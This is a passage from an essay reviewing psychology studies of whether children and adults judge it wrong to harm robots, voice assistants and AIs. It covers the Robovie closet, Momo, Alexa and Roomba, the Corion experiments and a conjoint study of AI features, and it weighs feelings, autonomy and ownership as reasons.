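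The change with age fits less well. Children's objections to hitting and yelling at the devices fell by 0.14 points a year, about twice what the same coefficients would predict from the decline in how much mind children attributed to them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and scales, but it suggests that something besides beliefs about the machines' minds may also have been changing. Flanagan and colleagues also found that some children who didn't think a device had feelings still thought it at least a little wrong to mistreat it.

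The evidence is also narrow. Reinecke and colleagues tested people from the United States and Canada using still pictures of one kind of robot with a humanlike body, and they recommend repeating the work with a real robot in the room. Zeng and colleagues have since tested 5- and 6-year-olds in Changsha, China, but they too used pictures, and they asked whom to save rather than whether it is okay to push someone.

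The robots in the first three experiments are also dated, because participants answered before the 2021 paper was published, and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Children who talk to chatbots may not stop believing in machine feelings at the same age. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study, children attributed about as much agency to a chatbot called SmartBot as to a human, Ms. Shelby, but less experience. Unlike in the earlier studies, older children attributed as much experience to the machine as younger ones did. If children of all ages judge harm by whether they think the victim can feel, and their beliefs about SmartBot don't change with age, then their judgments about tormenting it shouldn't change either. The study examined whether children believe what SmartBot tells them, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

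An experiment could go further by telling children what a robot can feel, so that their beliefs don't depend on their age or taste for make-believe. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) shows that this is practical with 6- to 9-year-olds. The researchers showed children pictures of four Nao robots that looked the same except for their colour. One could understand, remember and choose. Another could feel happy, sad and loving, and could tell nice from mean. A third could feel hunger, pain, tiredness and sickness, and the fourth had none of these capacities. In a follow-up with 96 children, the researchers also explained what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. Only two children kept getting the answers wrong and had to be replaced.

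In the first version, children preferred any robot with some kind of mind to the one with none as a friend. They were no more eager to befriend the robot that could feel pain and hunger than the one that could only think. But Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi measured liking, niceness and trust, not judgments of harm, and children may think it wrong to hurt a robot even if they don't want a friend who gets hungry and sick. An experimenter could use these robots in Matt's story, having him push the one that feels pain and then the one that only thinks, and ask children whether each push was okay.

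## The reasons children give for not harming robots and voice assistants

Researchers can find out whether a robot's feelings matter to children by telling them what it can feel, or by asking them why nobody should harm it. A child who says the robot would be sad is thinking of the robot, and one who says it cost a lot is thinking of the owner, though both might give the act the same rating.

### A robot that objects to the closet

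In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot called Robovie. For about 15 minutes, Robovie chatted with each child, talked about coral in an aquarium, asked for help with a ball blocking its way, and played I Spy. It also asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one. An operator controlled Robovie over a wireless network because the robot could not do all this by itself. When the interviewer later suggested that somebody was controlling it, 81% of the children disagreed.

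During the game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie that it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't finished its turn. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that "it doesn't matter to you." Robovie answered that it did matter, that the remark hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

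The children had therefore heard an adult and a robot disagree about whether the robot could mind how it was treated. The first experimenter then interviewed each child for 50 minutes, asking for judgments and reasons and sometimes pressing for a clearer answer. The table shows the percentage of each age group that gave each answer.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
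| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| The reason was fairness to Robovie or its well-being | 47% | 53% | 33% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |

The 15-year-olds were the least likely to believe that Robovie had feelings and the least likely to object to putting it in the closet. The differences between the 9- and 12-year-olds are less meaningful, because one child changes a group's percentage by more than three points. On a scale that combined 14 moral questions, the 15-year-olds scored significantly lower than either younger group, but the two younger groups did not differ significantly.

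Every child said it would be all right to put a broom in a closet, and 98% said it would not be all right to put a person there. Being put in a closet does no damage, so the 54% who objected to putting Robovie there were probably not worried that it would break. Kahn and colleagues knew from earlier studies of a robot dog that children who said it was not OK to destroy the dog might only have meant that it would be wasteful. The 79% of children who said no when asked whether aliens could crush Robovie and recycle the material might also have been objecting to waste.

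The children's reasons for not putting Robovie in the closet were much like their reasons for not putting a person there. They mentioned welfare about equally often (50% for Robovie, 55% for a person), but fairness more often for Robovie (35% versus 10%). One child said Robovie was just a robot, "but he has like feelings." Robovie had complained of unfairness, fear and hurt feelings, so some children may have been repeating what they had heard.

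Across all ages, 73% of the children said it was wrong to stop Robovie's turn, but only 60% said it had feelings, so at least 13% objected without clearly saying that Robovie had feelings. A child can find it unfair to skip a player's turn without thinking about how much the player suffers.

The researchers also grouped the children by their views of Robovie. Fifty-seven of the 90 scored high on questions about its mental life and whether it could be a friend, and about half of those also gave it high moral standing. Another 25 scored moderate to low on everything. The other eight gave Robovie high moral standing but moderate to low scores for mental life and friendship. This roughly fits the idea that people's moral concern for something depends on whether they think it has a mind. But the questions about mental life covered intelligence and interest as well as feelings, so the grouping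 can't show that feelings in particular mattered.

Children were concerned for Robovie but still saw it as property. Only 14% said that a person could not own it, and 11% said that a person could not sell it. People think of dogs similarly, as animals that can suffer and also belong to somebody. A child who objects to harming a robot may therefore be thinking of both its feelings and its owner.

### A blow with a book

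*Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) used a more violent act and a much simpler machine. Shen tested 60 children aged 8 and 9 and 60 adolescents aged 14 and 15 at the University of Washington. Half of each group met Momo, a toy robot about a foot tall with an iPhone for a face. The other half met Momo as a virtual agent, a character on the phone's screen that ran the same program without the robot's body.

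Momo told each participant about its hobbies, made a joke and returned a compliment. Shen made sure Momo misunderstood the participant at least twice, so that everyone saw its limits. Then an assistant who knew the plan came in to fetch a book and asked Momo how it was. Momo kept answering a different question. After five tries the assistant said "This is frustrating!", hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed and reported that it had lost some data.

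In an interview of about half an hour, Shen asked participants whether the blow was all right, why, and whether it would be all right in a country where people usually hit such robots. Shen asked the same questions about hitting a person, a pet and a basic cell phone that couldn't talk. Participants showed what Shen calls moral obligatory reasoning if they said the act was not all right, would still be wrong in the other country, and was wrong for the victim's own sake. Worrying that Momo's owner would be upset did not count. The table shows how many participants objected at all and how many met this stricter standard. The figures for the person and the phone come from participants who had met the robot.

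| Victim | Ages 8–9: objected | Ages 8–9: met the stricter standard | Ages 14–15: objected | Ages 14–15: met the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momo as a robot | 100% | 93% | 90% | 43% |
| Momo on a screen | 100% | 47% | 57% | 17% |
| Person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Basic phone | 70% | 3% | 47% | 0% |

We can learn little from a child's verdict of "not all right." Most of the younger children objected to hitting the phone, for example, but only one met the stricter standard. The others presumably thought that hitting phones is wasteful or bad behaviour. All the younger children also objected to hitting the Momo on the screen, though fewer than half met the stricter standard.

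Participants also rated how serious each act was, from 1 (all right) to 9 (not all right). The younger children who had met the robot gave averages of 5.10 for hitting the phone, 7.37 for the robot and 8.50 for a person. Their rating for the phone was nearly two thirds of the way from "all right" to their rating for the robot, so much of children's disapproval of hitting a robot may be disapproval of hitting any device. The rest could come from the robot's apparent feelings, or from its higher price and more humanlike appearance.

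The reasons changed with age. Among the younger children who met the stricter standard for the robot, 71% mentioned harm to its feelings and 36% mentioned physical harm. For a person, 43% mentioned feelings and 73% mentioned physical harm. These children seem to have found it easier to imagine a robot being upset than being physically hurt. If so, researchers who ask only whether a robot feels pain will underestimate how much its feelings matter to children.

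Only 13 of the 30 adolescents who met the robot reached the stricter standard. Three of them mentioned its welfare and five mentioned fairness. One participant said the blow from the book was unfair because Momo "had trouble hearing." In giving this reason, the participant treated Momo as someone who can be wronged but did not say whether the blow hurt.

Seven of the 13 gave a reason that Shen calls artificial emotion, meaning feelings that a machine shows or has because people programmed it that way. One 14-year-old thought that Momo had looked as if it cared, but added, "I don't know if he actually has real feelings," and so may have been judging by the robot's display of emotion. Another clearly attributed experience to the robot, arguing that if a robot's code makes it feel sad, it is sad all the same. Shen counted both as moral reasons. If Shen had excluded reasons that mentioned only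 emotions, real or artificial, 30% of adolescents would have met the standard for the robot instead of 43%.

Even on that narrower count, 53% of all participants who met Momo the robot passed, compared with 31% who passed a similar test in the Robovie study. This is surprising, since Momo was a toy that kept misunderstanding people, while Robovie had begged not to be left in the dark. The studies differed in many ways, including the children's ages, but the main reason may be the act itself. Adults teach children not to hit, but few teach them not to shut someone in a closet. In the Robovie study, an adult had also just told the children that the closet didn't matter to the robot. Concern for a robot evidently doesn't depend only on how much distress it shows.

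The robot's body also made a difference. Momo's face and words were the same on the phone as on the robot, yet participants of both ages were at least about twice as likely to meet the stricter standard for the robot. Among the younger children, 36% of those who met the robot mentioned physical harm to it, and none mentioned physical harm to the character on the phone. They mentioned emotions about equally often for both. A body seems to give children a reason to object beyond any feelings they attribute to the machine.

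### Yelling at a vacuum cleaner

Most children will never meet Robovie, but many live with a voice assistant or a robot vacuum. Around 2020, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed children about Alexa, Roomba and the humanoid robot Nao. Of these children, 82% already knew Alexa and 69% knew Roomba.

The children mostly denied that Alexa and Roomba had physical sensations. According to Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness*, they thought neither was ticklish or would feel pain from a pinch. They also gave both devices very low ratings for experience. But they still rated it wrong to hit or yell at them. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 meant "not okay a medium amount," the average was 1.95 for Alexa and about the same for Roomba.

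This disapproval declined with age. If it fell by a steady 0.14 points a year, the average for the three devices would be about 2.4 at age 4 and 1.4 at age 11, so even the oldest children would still think it at least a little wrong to attack a vacuum cleaner.

Flanagan has suggested that 4- and 5-year-olds think people aren't free to harm robots and voice assistants, whereas older children think people are free to, even though it's "not great." If so, children would be changing their minds about how strict the rule is, not only about what machines can feel. The interviews didn't test this directly, because the scale measured how wrong an act was, not whether people have the right to do it.

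Children did attribute more of a mind to Alexa than to Roomba, though not much. Alexa averaged 1.06 out of 3, or about "a little bit," and Roomba averaged 0.66. Flanagan and colleagues also found that children who thought Nao could get upset tended to think it could feel hunger and pain, while for Alexa, getting upset went with thinking and knowing good from bad. Children may therefore believe that a voice assistant can be upset by an insult although it has no body to hurt, which would fit what the younger children said about Momo. But this can't explain why they protected Roomba almost as much, since Roomba scored low on both experience and mind.

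Children may plausibly object to hitting a Roomba because it might break and somebody paid for it. Yelling seems like a better test of whether they think a device has feelings, since it rarely breaks anything, but one 10-year-old objected that "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly." Another 10-year-old said it was wrong because "the robot will actually feel really sad." These were spontaneous remarks, and the researchers didn't count how many children gave each kind of reason. Still, two children of the same age can give the same verdict while one thinks of the device as equipment and the other thinks it has feelings. Some children may also think yelling is rude wherever it happens.

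### Keeping an AI in working order

Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Empathy or Utility*, randomly assigned 80 children aged 4 to 8 to tell stories with either a person or an AI. They then asked each child how they should treat their partner and why.

Children thought they should treat both a human partner and an AI partner morally, but for different reasons. They wanted to treat the person well because of the person's needs and feelings, and the AI well so that it would stay useful. Consistent with these reasons, they denied that the AI had feelings or basic physical needs. Oh and colleagues conclude that children aren't confusing AI with people when they extend moral consideration to it.

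Because the researchers assigned the partners at random, the contrast is unlikely to reflect differences between the two groups of children. But its size is unknown. The study appeared as a one-page conference abstract, which doesn't report how many children gave each kind of reason or how the researchers classified their answers. A summary this short could easily omit a few children who worried about the AI's feelings.

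The classification matters because "it might break" can mean more than one thing. A child might be thinking of the stories she would miss, or of her family having to buy a new device. But breaking is also the worst thing that can happen to a machine, and a young child might mention it out of concern for the machine, just as she might say that a kick hurts a dog. One of Shen's participants said that Momo is "meant to be a happy robot." This reason refers to the robot's purpose but hardly treats it as a mere tool, and Shen counted it as concern for Momo itself.

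Most of the 8- and 9-year-olds who met Momo in Shen's study appealed to its feelings, but the younger children in the storytelling study did not do the same for the AI. Age can't explain this difference, because younger children usually attribute more feelings to machines. The children in Shen's study had just watched someone hit the robot, which then looked dazed, and this may have brought feelings to mind. The children in the storytelling study had worked on a story with the AI, so they had good reason to think about its usefulness. The studies are also ten years apart, and children may have learned more about AI in the meantime.

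### What children think chatbots feel

Another recent study suggests that young children don't always deny that AI has feelings. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, had 23 children aged 5 and 6 tell stories with a parent, with a chatbot, and with both together. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and appeared on screen as Fluffo, a cartoon red panda with a moving face. Only two of the children had used such a chatbot before.

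The children then answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. They said yes to an average of 3.57 of the five questions about emotions for Fluffo and 4.86 for the parent. Their answers about Fluffo's emotions varied widely, with scores from 0 to 5. They more often said that it could understand and learn, with an average of 4.44 out of 5.

The study's design encouraged children to say that Fluffo had feelings. The experimenters introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, so a child who said that Fluffo gets sad may have been talking about the red panda in the story rather than the program. Young children also tend to answer yes when they are unsure. Either could explain why the children in Kim and colleagues' study so often attributed emotions to Fluffo, while the 80 children in the other storytelling study denied that the AI had feelings.

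Kim and colleagues also measured brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp, and got usable results from 18 children. When alone with Fluffo, children who thought it was more able to see and hear showed more activity in a brain area linked to thinking about other minds. This is some evidence that the children weren't just saying yes out of habit, but the activity was linked to their answers about seeing and hearing, not those about emotions. The researchers didn't ask whether it would be wrong to be mean to Fluffo, so the study doesn't show whether the feelings children attributed to it would have affected their moral judgments.

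Children's views of chatbots may also shift from moment to moment. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research on large language model (LLM) chatbots, describes 12 studies in which children alternated between treating the AI as a peer who deserves respect and as an object they could manipulate. The review also found that children explain technical failures by attributing human inner states to the chatbot. A child might decide that a chatbot that stops answering is in a bad mood. The feelings a child attributes to a chatbot in an interview may therefore depend on what it has just done.

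Surveys of older users are weaker evidence about this than they seem, because a child can enjoy a chatbot's company and believe that it recognises when she is sad without believing that it can be sad itself. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 children in the UK by Internet Matters, 35% of those who used chatbots said that it was like talking to a friend. HerFamily reports research by the phone company Vodafone in which 39% of children thought that chatbots can understand emotions as people do.

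### Whether the stated reasons explain the verdicts

These studies are evidence that children can object to harming a machine without thinking it can suffer. They objected to hitting phones and yelling at vacuum cleaners, and some who objected to interrupting a robot's turn did not say that the robot had feelings. But it is less certain that the reasons children gave were their actual reasons for objecting.

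An interviewer usually asks for a reason after the child has given a verdict, and the child then has to come up with one. Haidt's story of Julie and Mark shows that even adults may keep a verdict after their reasons for it have failed. Children have reasons ready because adults tell them that hitting hurts people and that rough handling breaks devices. A child who feels uneasy about being mean to an AI could say that it might break simply because that is the warning adults give about electrical devices.

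A child who leaves out a reason may still accept it. A child who says that Alexa might break could also believe that Alexa would be sad, and might say so if the interviewer asked for another reason. Children's explanations could therefore fail to show a real influence of the feelings they attribute to the victim. In the experiments with Matt and Drew, Reinecke and colleagues found that children who attributed more experience to the victim tended to judge mistreatment more harshly, whether or not they would have mentioned feelings in their explanations.

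Researchers can also read too much into what children say about a robot's feelings. Severson and Carlson (2010) asked whether children who attribute inner states to robots believe what they say or are only pretending. A child who says that Robovie was scared may be continuing a game of pretend that started when Robovie spoke, and her real objection may be that an adult broke a promise of fair turns.

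Flanagan and colleagues propose varying a machine's value as property separately from its apparent abilities, which would avoid relying on children's explanations. An experimenter could tell children that a robot belongs to nobody and will be scrapped tomorrow, and tell some of them that it can feel and others that it can't. If children object to hitting it only when told it can feel, its feelings matter to them whatever reason they give. If they object just as much when told it can't, neither its feelings nor its usefulness can fully explain their objection.

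## What changes when adults are told that an AI can feel

Some researchers have told one group of adults that an AI can feel and another group that it can't. This method is especially useful with adults, because those who judged the stories about Drew mostly agreed that the robot could feel almost nothing.

As with the children's ratings, a correlation between adults' beliefs and their moral concern doesn't show that one causes the other. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) surveyed 300 US adults for *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* and found that being a science fiction fan was one of the strongest predictors of moral concern for AIs. If science fiction films also lead fans to believe that robots have feelings, that belief and moral concern will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Researchers can adjust for participants' taste in films only if they asked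 about it.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who reads that an AI can feel, the two groups will have similar numbers of science fiction fans, people who like robots, and people who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Readers' existing sympathy for AIs also can't affect the coin toss. If the groups then differ in moral concern by more than chance would explain, the description must have caused the difference. But it may not have done so by making readers believe the AI can feel, since a description can change several beliefs at once.

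### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults in total. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. The researchers varied whether Corion had sentience, which they define as the capacity to sense and feel, and whether it had autonomy, the capacity to govern itself. Autonomy is similar to agency, but it concerns independence and having one's own goals more than memory or planning.

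In Experiment 2, 256 participants read seven statements about Corion and a short example. One group read that Corion had a wide range of moods and emotions, and that it felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time when a cool breeze cooled the room. The other group read that Corion had no moods or emotions and felt nothing when the breeze came. Experiment 1 used the same structure with a separate group of 254 participants, but varied Corion's autonomy. When the breeze came, the autonomous Corion turned itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone had a calculation for it to do.

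All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped for the day. They rated Corion's capacities, such as feeling pain and perceiving with its senses, from 0 to 100. They also completed two moral questionnaires with scales from 1 to 7. Moral Treatment included the statement that robots and AIs deserve respect, and Scope of Justice included the statement that considerations of fairness apply to them too.

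In Experiment 2, participants who read that Corion could feel rated its sentience at 69 on average, compared with 6 in the other group. Moral concern differed much less, with the first group scoring about 0.41 points higher on the Scope of Justice measure.

Psychologists often compare effects across different scales using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much people within a group typically vary. On Scope of Justice it was about 1.6 points, so *d* was 0.41 / 1.6, or about 0.26. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who read about the sentient Corion would have the higher moral score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. For ratings of Corion's sentience, *d* was 2.91, so that person would give the higher rating about 98% of the time.

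The effect on Moral Treatment (*d* = 0.24) fell just short of statistical significance. But it was almost the same size as the effect on the other kind of moral concern, so the difference in significance is not good evidence that the description affected only one of them.

Autonomy seemed to matter more than sentience. In Experiment 1, describing Corion as autonomous raised Moral Treatment by 0.44 and Scope of Justice by 0.33. But it also raised ratings of Corion's sentience by about 30 points, although nobody had told these participants that Corion could feel. In Experiment 2, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. Neither experiment can therefore separate the effect of feeling from the effect of autonomy.

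The example about the breeze may have contributed to this. An assistant that turns itself on when the room gets cooler must have sensed the change, and perceiving with the senses counted towards the sentience rating. Corion's decision to read about wind also looks like curiosity, and a participant could reasonably think that something with its own interests enjoys pursuing them.

### Separating feeling from autonomy

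In Experiments 3 (741 participants) and 4 (1,451 participants), Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Participants who read that Corion was autonomous were now also told whether it could feel, so they had less to guess. Autonomy still raised ratings of sentience, but *d* was only about 0.25, compared with 1.30 in Experiment 1. In Experiment 4, the researchers also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the words brought other ideas to mind.

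The table shows the effects on moral concern. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions of other statistics in the paper.

| Experiment | Sentience: Moral Treatment | Sentience: Scope of Justice | Autonomy: Moral Treatment | Autonomy: Scope of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
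| 4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Sentience had a larger effect than autonomy in both experiments that tested them together. This doesn't really contradict the first two experiments, which were small enough that each *d* has a margin of error of about ±0.25. The larger effect of autonomy in Experiment 1 could therefore be due to chance. Or autonomy may have made participants think Corion was sentient, an effect that was much weaker once the description covered both traits. Attitudes to AI may also have shifted, since the researchers ran Experiment 3 after the release of ChatGPT.

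Pauketat and colleagues then pooled 42 effects from all four experiments and found an average effect of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. But these effects cover seven outcomes, including ratings of Corion's mind and support for banning advanced AI, so the averages don't show that sentience has a larger effect on moral concern. If we average only the effects on moral concern, giving larger experiments more weight, the effect of sentience is 0.32 on Moral Treatment and 0.25 on Scope of Justice, while the effect of autonomy is 0.25 and 0.18. Sentience has the larger effect on both measures, but the differences are so small that they could be due to chance.

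The experience account has a harder time explaining the results for the assistant that was autonomous but felt nothing. In Experiment 4, participants who read about it showed more moral concern than those who read about an assistant that had neither autonomy nor feeling. One capacity seemed to be enough to raise concern, since participants who read about an assistant with both did not show the most, though we might expect them to if each capacity added something.

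Participants may not have accepted that an assistant with its own goals could feel nothing, but this probably explains only a small part of the result. In Experiment 4, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by about a tenth as much as describing it as sentient did. If moral concern depended only on how sentient Corion seemed, autonomy should also have had about a tenth of the effect on moral concern. Instead, its effect on Moral Treatment was nearly as large as that of sentience (0.24 compared with 0.28). Some participants may have thought it was wrong to interfere with something that has its own goals, whether or not it minds.

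An exploratory analysis by Pauketat and colleagues suggested that the descriptions affected moral concern by changing how sentient and autonomous Corion seemed. This part of the evidence is only correlational, because it relies on participants' own ratings of Corion, which the researchers couldn't assign at random. For example, a science fiction fan might rate Corion as more sentient and also care more about AIs.

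### Why moral concern changed so little

The moral questionnaires were about robots and AIs in general, not about Corion. A participant might be sure that Corion hated working overtime and still think that ChatGPT feels nothing, so she would have no reason to change her answer about whether robots and AIs deserve respect. The experiments measured how far a story about one fictional assistant changes attitudes to robots and AIs in general, and it is a little surprising that the story changed them at all. They don't show how much worse people think it is to harm a particular AI once they believe it can feel. The researchers could have tested this more directly by asking whether Corion's boss treated it wrongly.

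It is also uncertain how many participants believed an AI could be like Corion. People can correctly say that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin without believing he exists. Participants may likewise have rated Corion as sentient because the story said so, then answered the moral questions with real machines in mind.

People may see a large gap between Corion and real machines. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The typical member of the public put the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed at 5%. On average, the public said they would need to be 62% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral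 consideration. Nearly half (47%) thought AI would never be capable of pleasure or pain. People with these views could easily rate Corion as highly sentient without becoming more concerned about AIs in general.

In Experiments 1, 3 and 4, participants who read about an autonomous Corion were also more likely to think that AIs may harm people. Describing Corion as sentient had this effect only in Experiment 2. Describing it as autonomous therefore increased both moral concern and fear, so it is hard to predict how people would treat an independent AI. They might be more willing to protect it if they also knew that it meant well.

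### Which AI would it be worse to harm?

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment that tested 11 features, including autonomy, physical appearance and several kinds of good behaviour. Each of 1,163 US adults read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and chose the being in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. The researchers randomly selected seven of the features for each participant and randomly varied the two beings on each. The pair below is an invented example that uses the study's features.

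| Feature | First being | Second being |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Human-like | None |
| Expresses emotions | Not at all | To a great extent |
| Cooperates with humans | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Tries to avoid being damaged | To a great extent | Not at all |
| Behaves autonomously | Not at all | Somewhat |
| Communicates in human language | To a great extent | To a great extent |
| Purpose | Work for a business | Social companionship |

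A single choice doesn't show why a participant thought it would be worse to harm one of two beings. She may have chosen it because it expresses emotions, because it is a companion or because it is more autonomous. But participants evaluated 30,238 descriptions in all, and the researchers varied the features at random, so the beings that expressed emotions had much the same mix of bodies, purposes and other features as those that didn't. If participants chose the beings that expressed emotions more often than the others, the emotions must be the reason.

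The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that participants would choose a being. Unless otherwise noted, it compares beings that had the feature "to a great extent" with those that did not have it at all.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
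| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid being damaged | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Intelligent "to a great extent", compared with "somewhat" | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | 6.6 |

Participants were also 8 to 12 points more likely to choose a social companion than a being that worked for a business, provided entertainment or served as a subject in experiments.

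Participants had to choose one being from each pair, even if they saw nothing wrong with harming any AI. As in the tasks with medicine and sinking boats, the percentages therefore measure which beings people prioritize, not how wrong they think it is to harm each AI. The choices also required no sacrifice from participants, unlike decisions about a real chatbot that appears to suffer.

Acting on moral judgments had the largest effect, though its lead over expressing emotions could be chance. This fits poorly with the idea that people base protection on experience and blame on agency, because telling right from wrong was one of the capacities most closely related to agency in the 2007 survey of 13 characters. Gray and Wegner have also proposed that people tend to see others as either moral agents or moral patients, so that seeing something as more of an agent makes it seem less of a patient.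 If these ideas are right, telling people that an AI acts on moral judgments should have made harming it seem no worse, or even less bad.

Ladak and colleagues instead emphasise prosociality (behaving well towards others), which they say covers four of the five strongest features. They suggest that people see AIs as threatening and grant them moral consideration only to the extent that the AIs show good intentions. The fear that autonomy aroused in the Corion experiments fits this. But people may also think it is worse to harm someone good, whether or not they feel threatened. Children cared less about bullies than about shoes, even though a bully in a picture poses little threat. If fear is the reason, good intentions should matter most for powerful AIs and for participants who worry about AI.

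People may have responded to a human-like body because they took it as a sign of a mind. Ladak and colleagues doubt this, because the descriptions also included more direct signs of a mind, such as expressing emotions. But each participant saw only seven features, so a participant who read about the beings' bodies had only a 60% chance of also reading about whether they expressed emotions. The others could still have guessed this from the body. The researchers suggest instead that people may favour whatever resembles them, as they often favour members of their own group. When they asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen beings that seemed more human.

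People may also find it easier to imagine harming something with a body, since kicking a robot looks more like violence than deleting a program does. But a robot-like body had less than half the effect of a human-like one, so having a body can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether expressing emotion is evidence of experience

Ladak and colleagues deliberately described what the AIs do without saying that they feel anything, because people who think AIs can't have feelings would have found it hard to judge an AI that supposedly did. With this wording, participants who think AIs can feel could treat an emotional expression as evidence of feeling, while the others could respond to the behaviour alone. But we don't know how many participants did each.

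Ladak, Harris and Anthis interpreted this feature in two ways. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier version of the paper, they reasoned that expressing emotions implies having them, so the mind perception account predicts a large effect. In the 2024 version, they counted emotional expression as a prosocial trait. Both versions used the same data, so the results alone can't show which interpretation is better.

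Trying to avoid damage had only about half the effect of expressing emotions, and no reliably larger effect than being able to use language. This is surprising if participants were looking for signs of experience, because an AI that avoids damage might be avoiding pain, and pain seems more relevant to harm than most emotions are. Perhaps avoiding damage is just a poor sign of pain. Robot vacuum cleaners back away from stairs, for example, but few adults would conclude that they are afraid of falling. An AI that protects itself may also sound difficult to switch off, which could make people less sympathetic.

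Recognising emotions also had a larger effect than the experience account would predict, adding 18 points. The 2007 survey linked this ability to agency, and an AI can work out that its user is sad without feeling anything itself. People therefore seem to care about how an AI relates to others as well as what it might feel.

On the other hand, expressing emotions isn't always prosocial. An AI that is constantly angry at its users also expresses emotions to a great extent, and the descriptions didn't say which emotions the AI expressed. Participants may have imagined mostly friendly ones, particularly if the AI was a companion. The study didn't directly measure friendliness, which may be what mattered.

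Many people seem to treat what an AI communicates about itself as evidence. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 48% of the public and 34% of AI researchers rated an AI's statements about its own subjective experience as very or extremely important for deciding whether it has any. More of the public (73%) gave this rating to the opinions of neuroscientists and psychologists. Someone who believes an AI's claim to have an emotion would probably also take its expression of that emotion seriously, though claiming and expressing are not quite the same.

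Ladak and colleagues may already have data that could help show whether people respond to emotional expression itself or treat it as evidence of feeling. They asked participants whether artificial beings could ever experience pain or pleasure, but didn't use the answers in further analysis. If expression matters only as evidence, it should make no difference to participants who are certain that no artificial being could feel. If it still affects their choices, they must be responding to the expression itself. A new experiment could also tell participants that two AIs express the same emotions but only one feels them.

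### What people say earns moral consideration

Dreksler and colleagues directly asked participants to rate how much each of eight mental capacities contributes to an entity deserving moral consideration, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Capacity | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 2.87 | 2.90 |
| Emotions | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| Pleasure and pain | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Free will | 2.68 | 2.68 |
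| Perception and awareness | 2.67 | 1.92 |
| Subjective experience | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Motivation and action | 2.45 | 2.21 |
| Intelligence | 2.35 | 1.58 |

The AI researchers' answers fit the experience account fairly well. They gave high ratings to emotions and to pleasure and pain, and the lowest to intelligence. But they rated self-awareness just as highly, which isn't obviously a matter of feeling good or bad. The public's ratings varied much less, with only about half a point between the highest and lowest. People in this group thought free will contributes about as much as subjective experience.

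Some people may assume that these capacities go together. Dreksler and colleagues asked 271 members of the public which capacities something needs to be sentient, and 83% chose self-awareness, 65% free will and only 59% pleasure and pain. People who think this way may conclude that an AI described as "sentient" also has a will of its own. Participants in a pilot study by Pauketat and colleagues had a similarly broad idea of sentience. But in Experiment 4, the descriptions of Corion had about the same effect without the labels, so the word "sentience" probably didn't cause most of it.

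People's stated views broadly match what affected their judgments of AIs like Corion. The public rated free will about as highly as subjective experience, and describing an AI as autonomous or as sentient had fairly similar effects on moral concern. Emotions also ranked near the top, both in the survey and when people chose which AI it would be worse to harm.

The public and the AI researchers both ranked intelligence last, but making an AI very intelligent instead of somewhat intelligent added 8.4 points to its chance of being chosen. The same step from somewhat to very added 7.7 points for cooperation and 7.5 for recognising emotions. Intelligence looks weak in the table of features mainly because the study included no AI that lacked it entirely.

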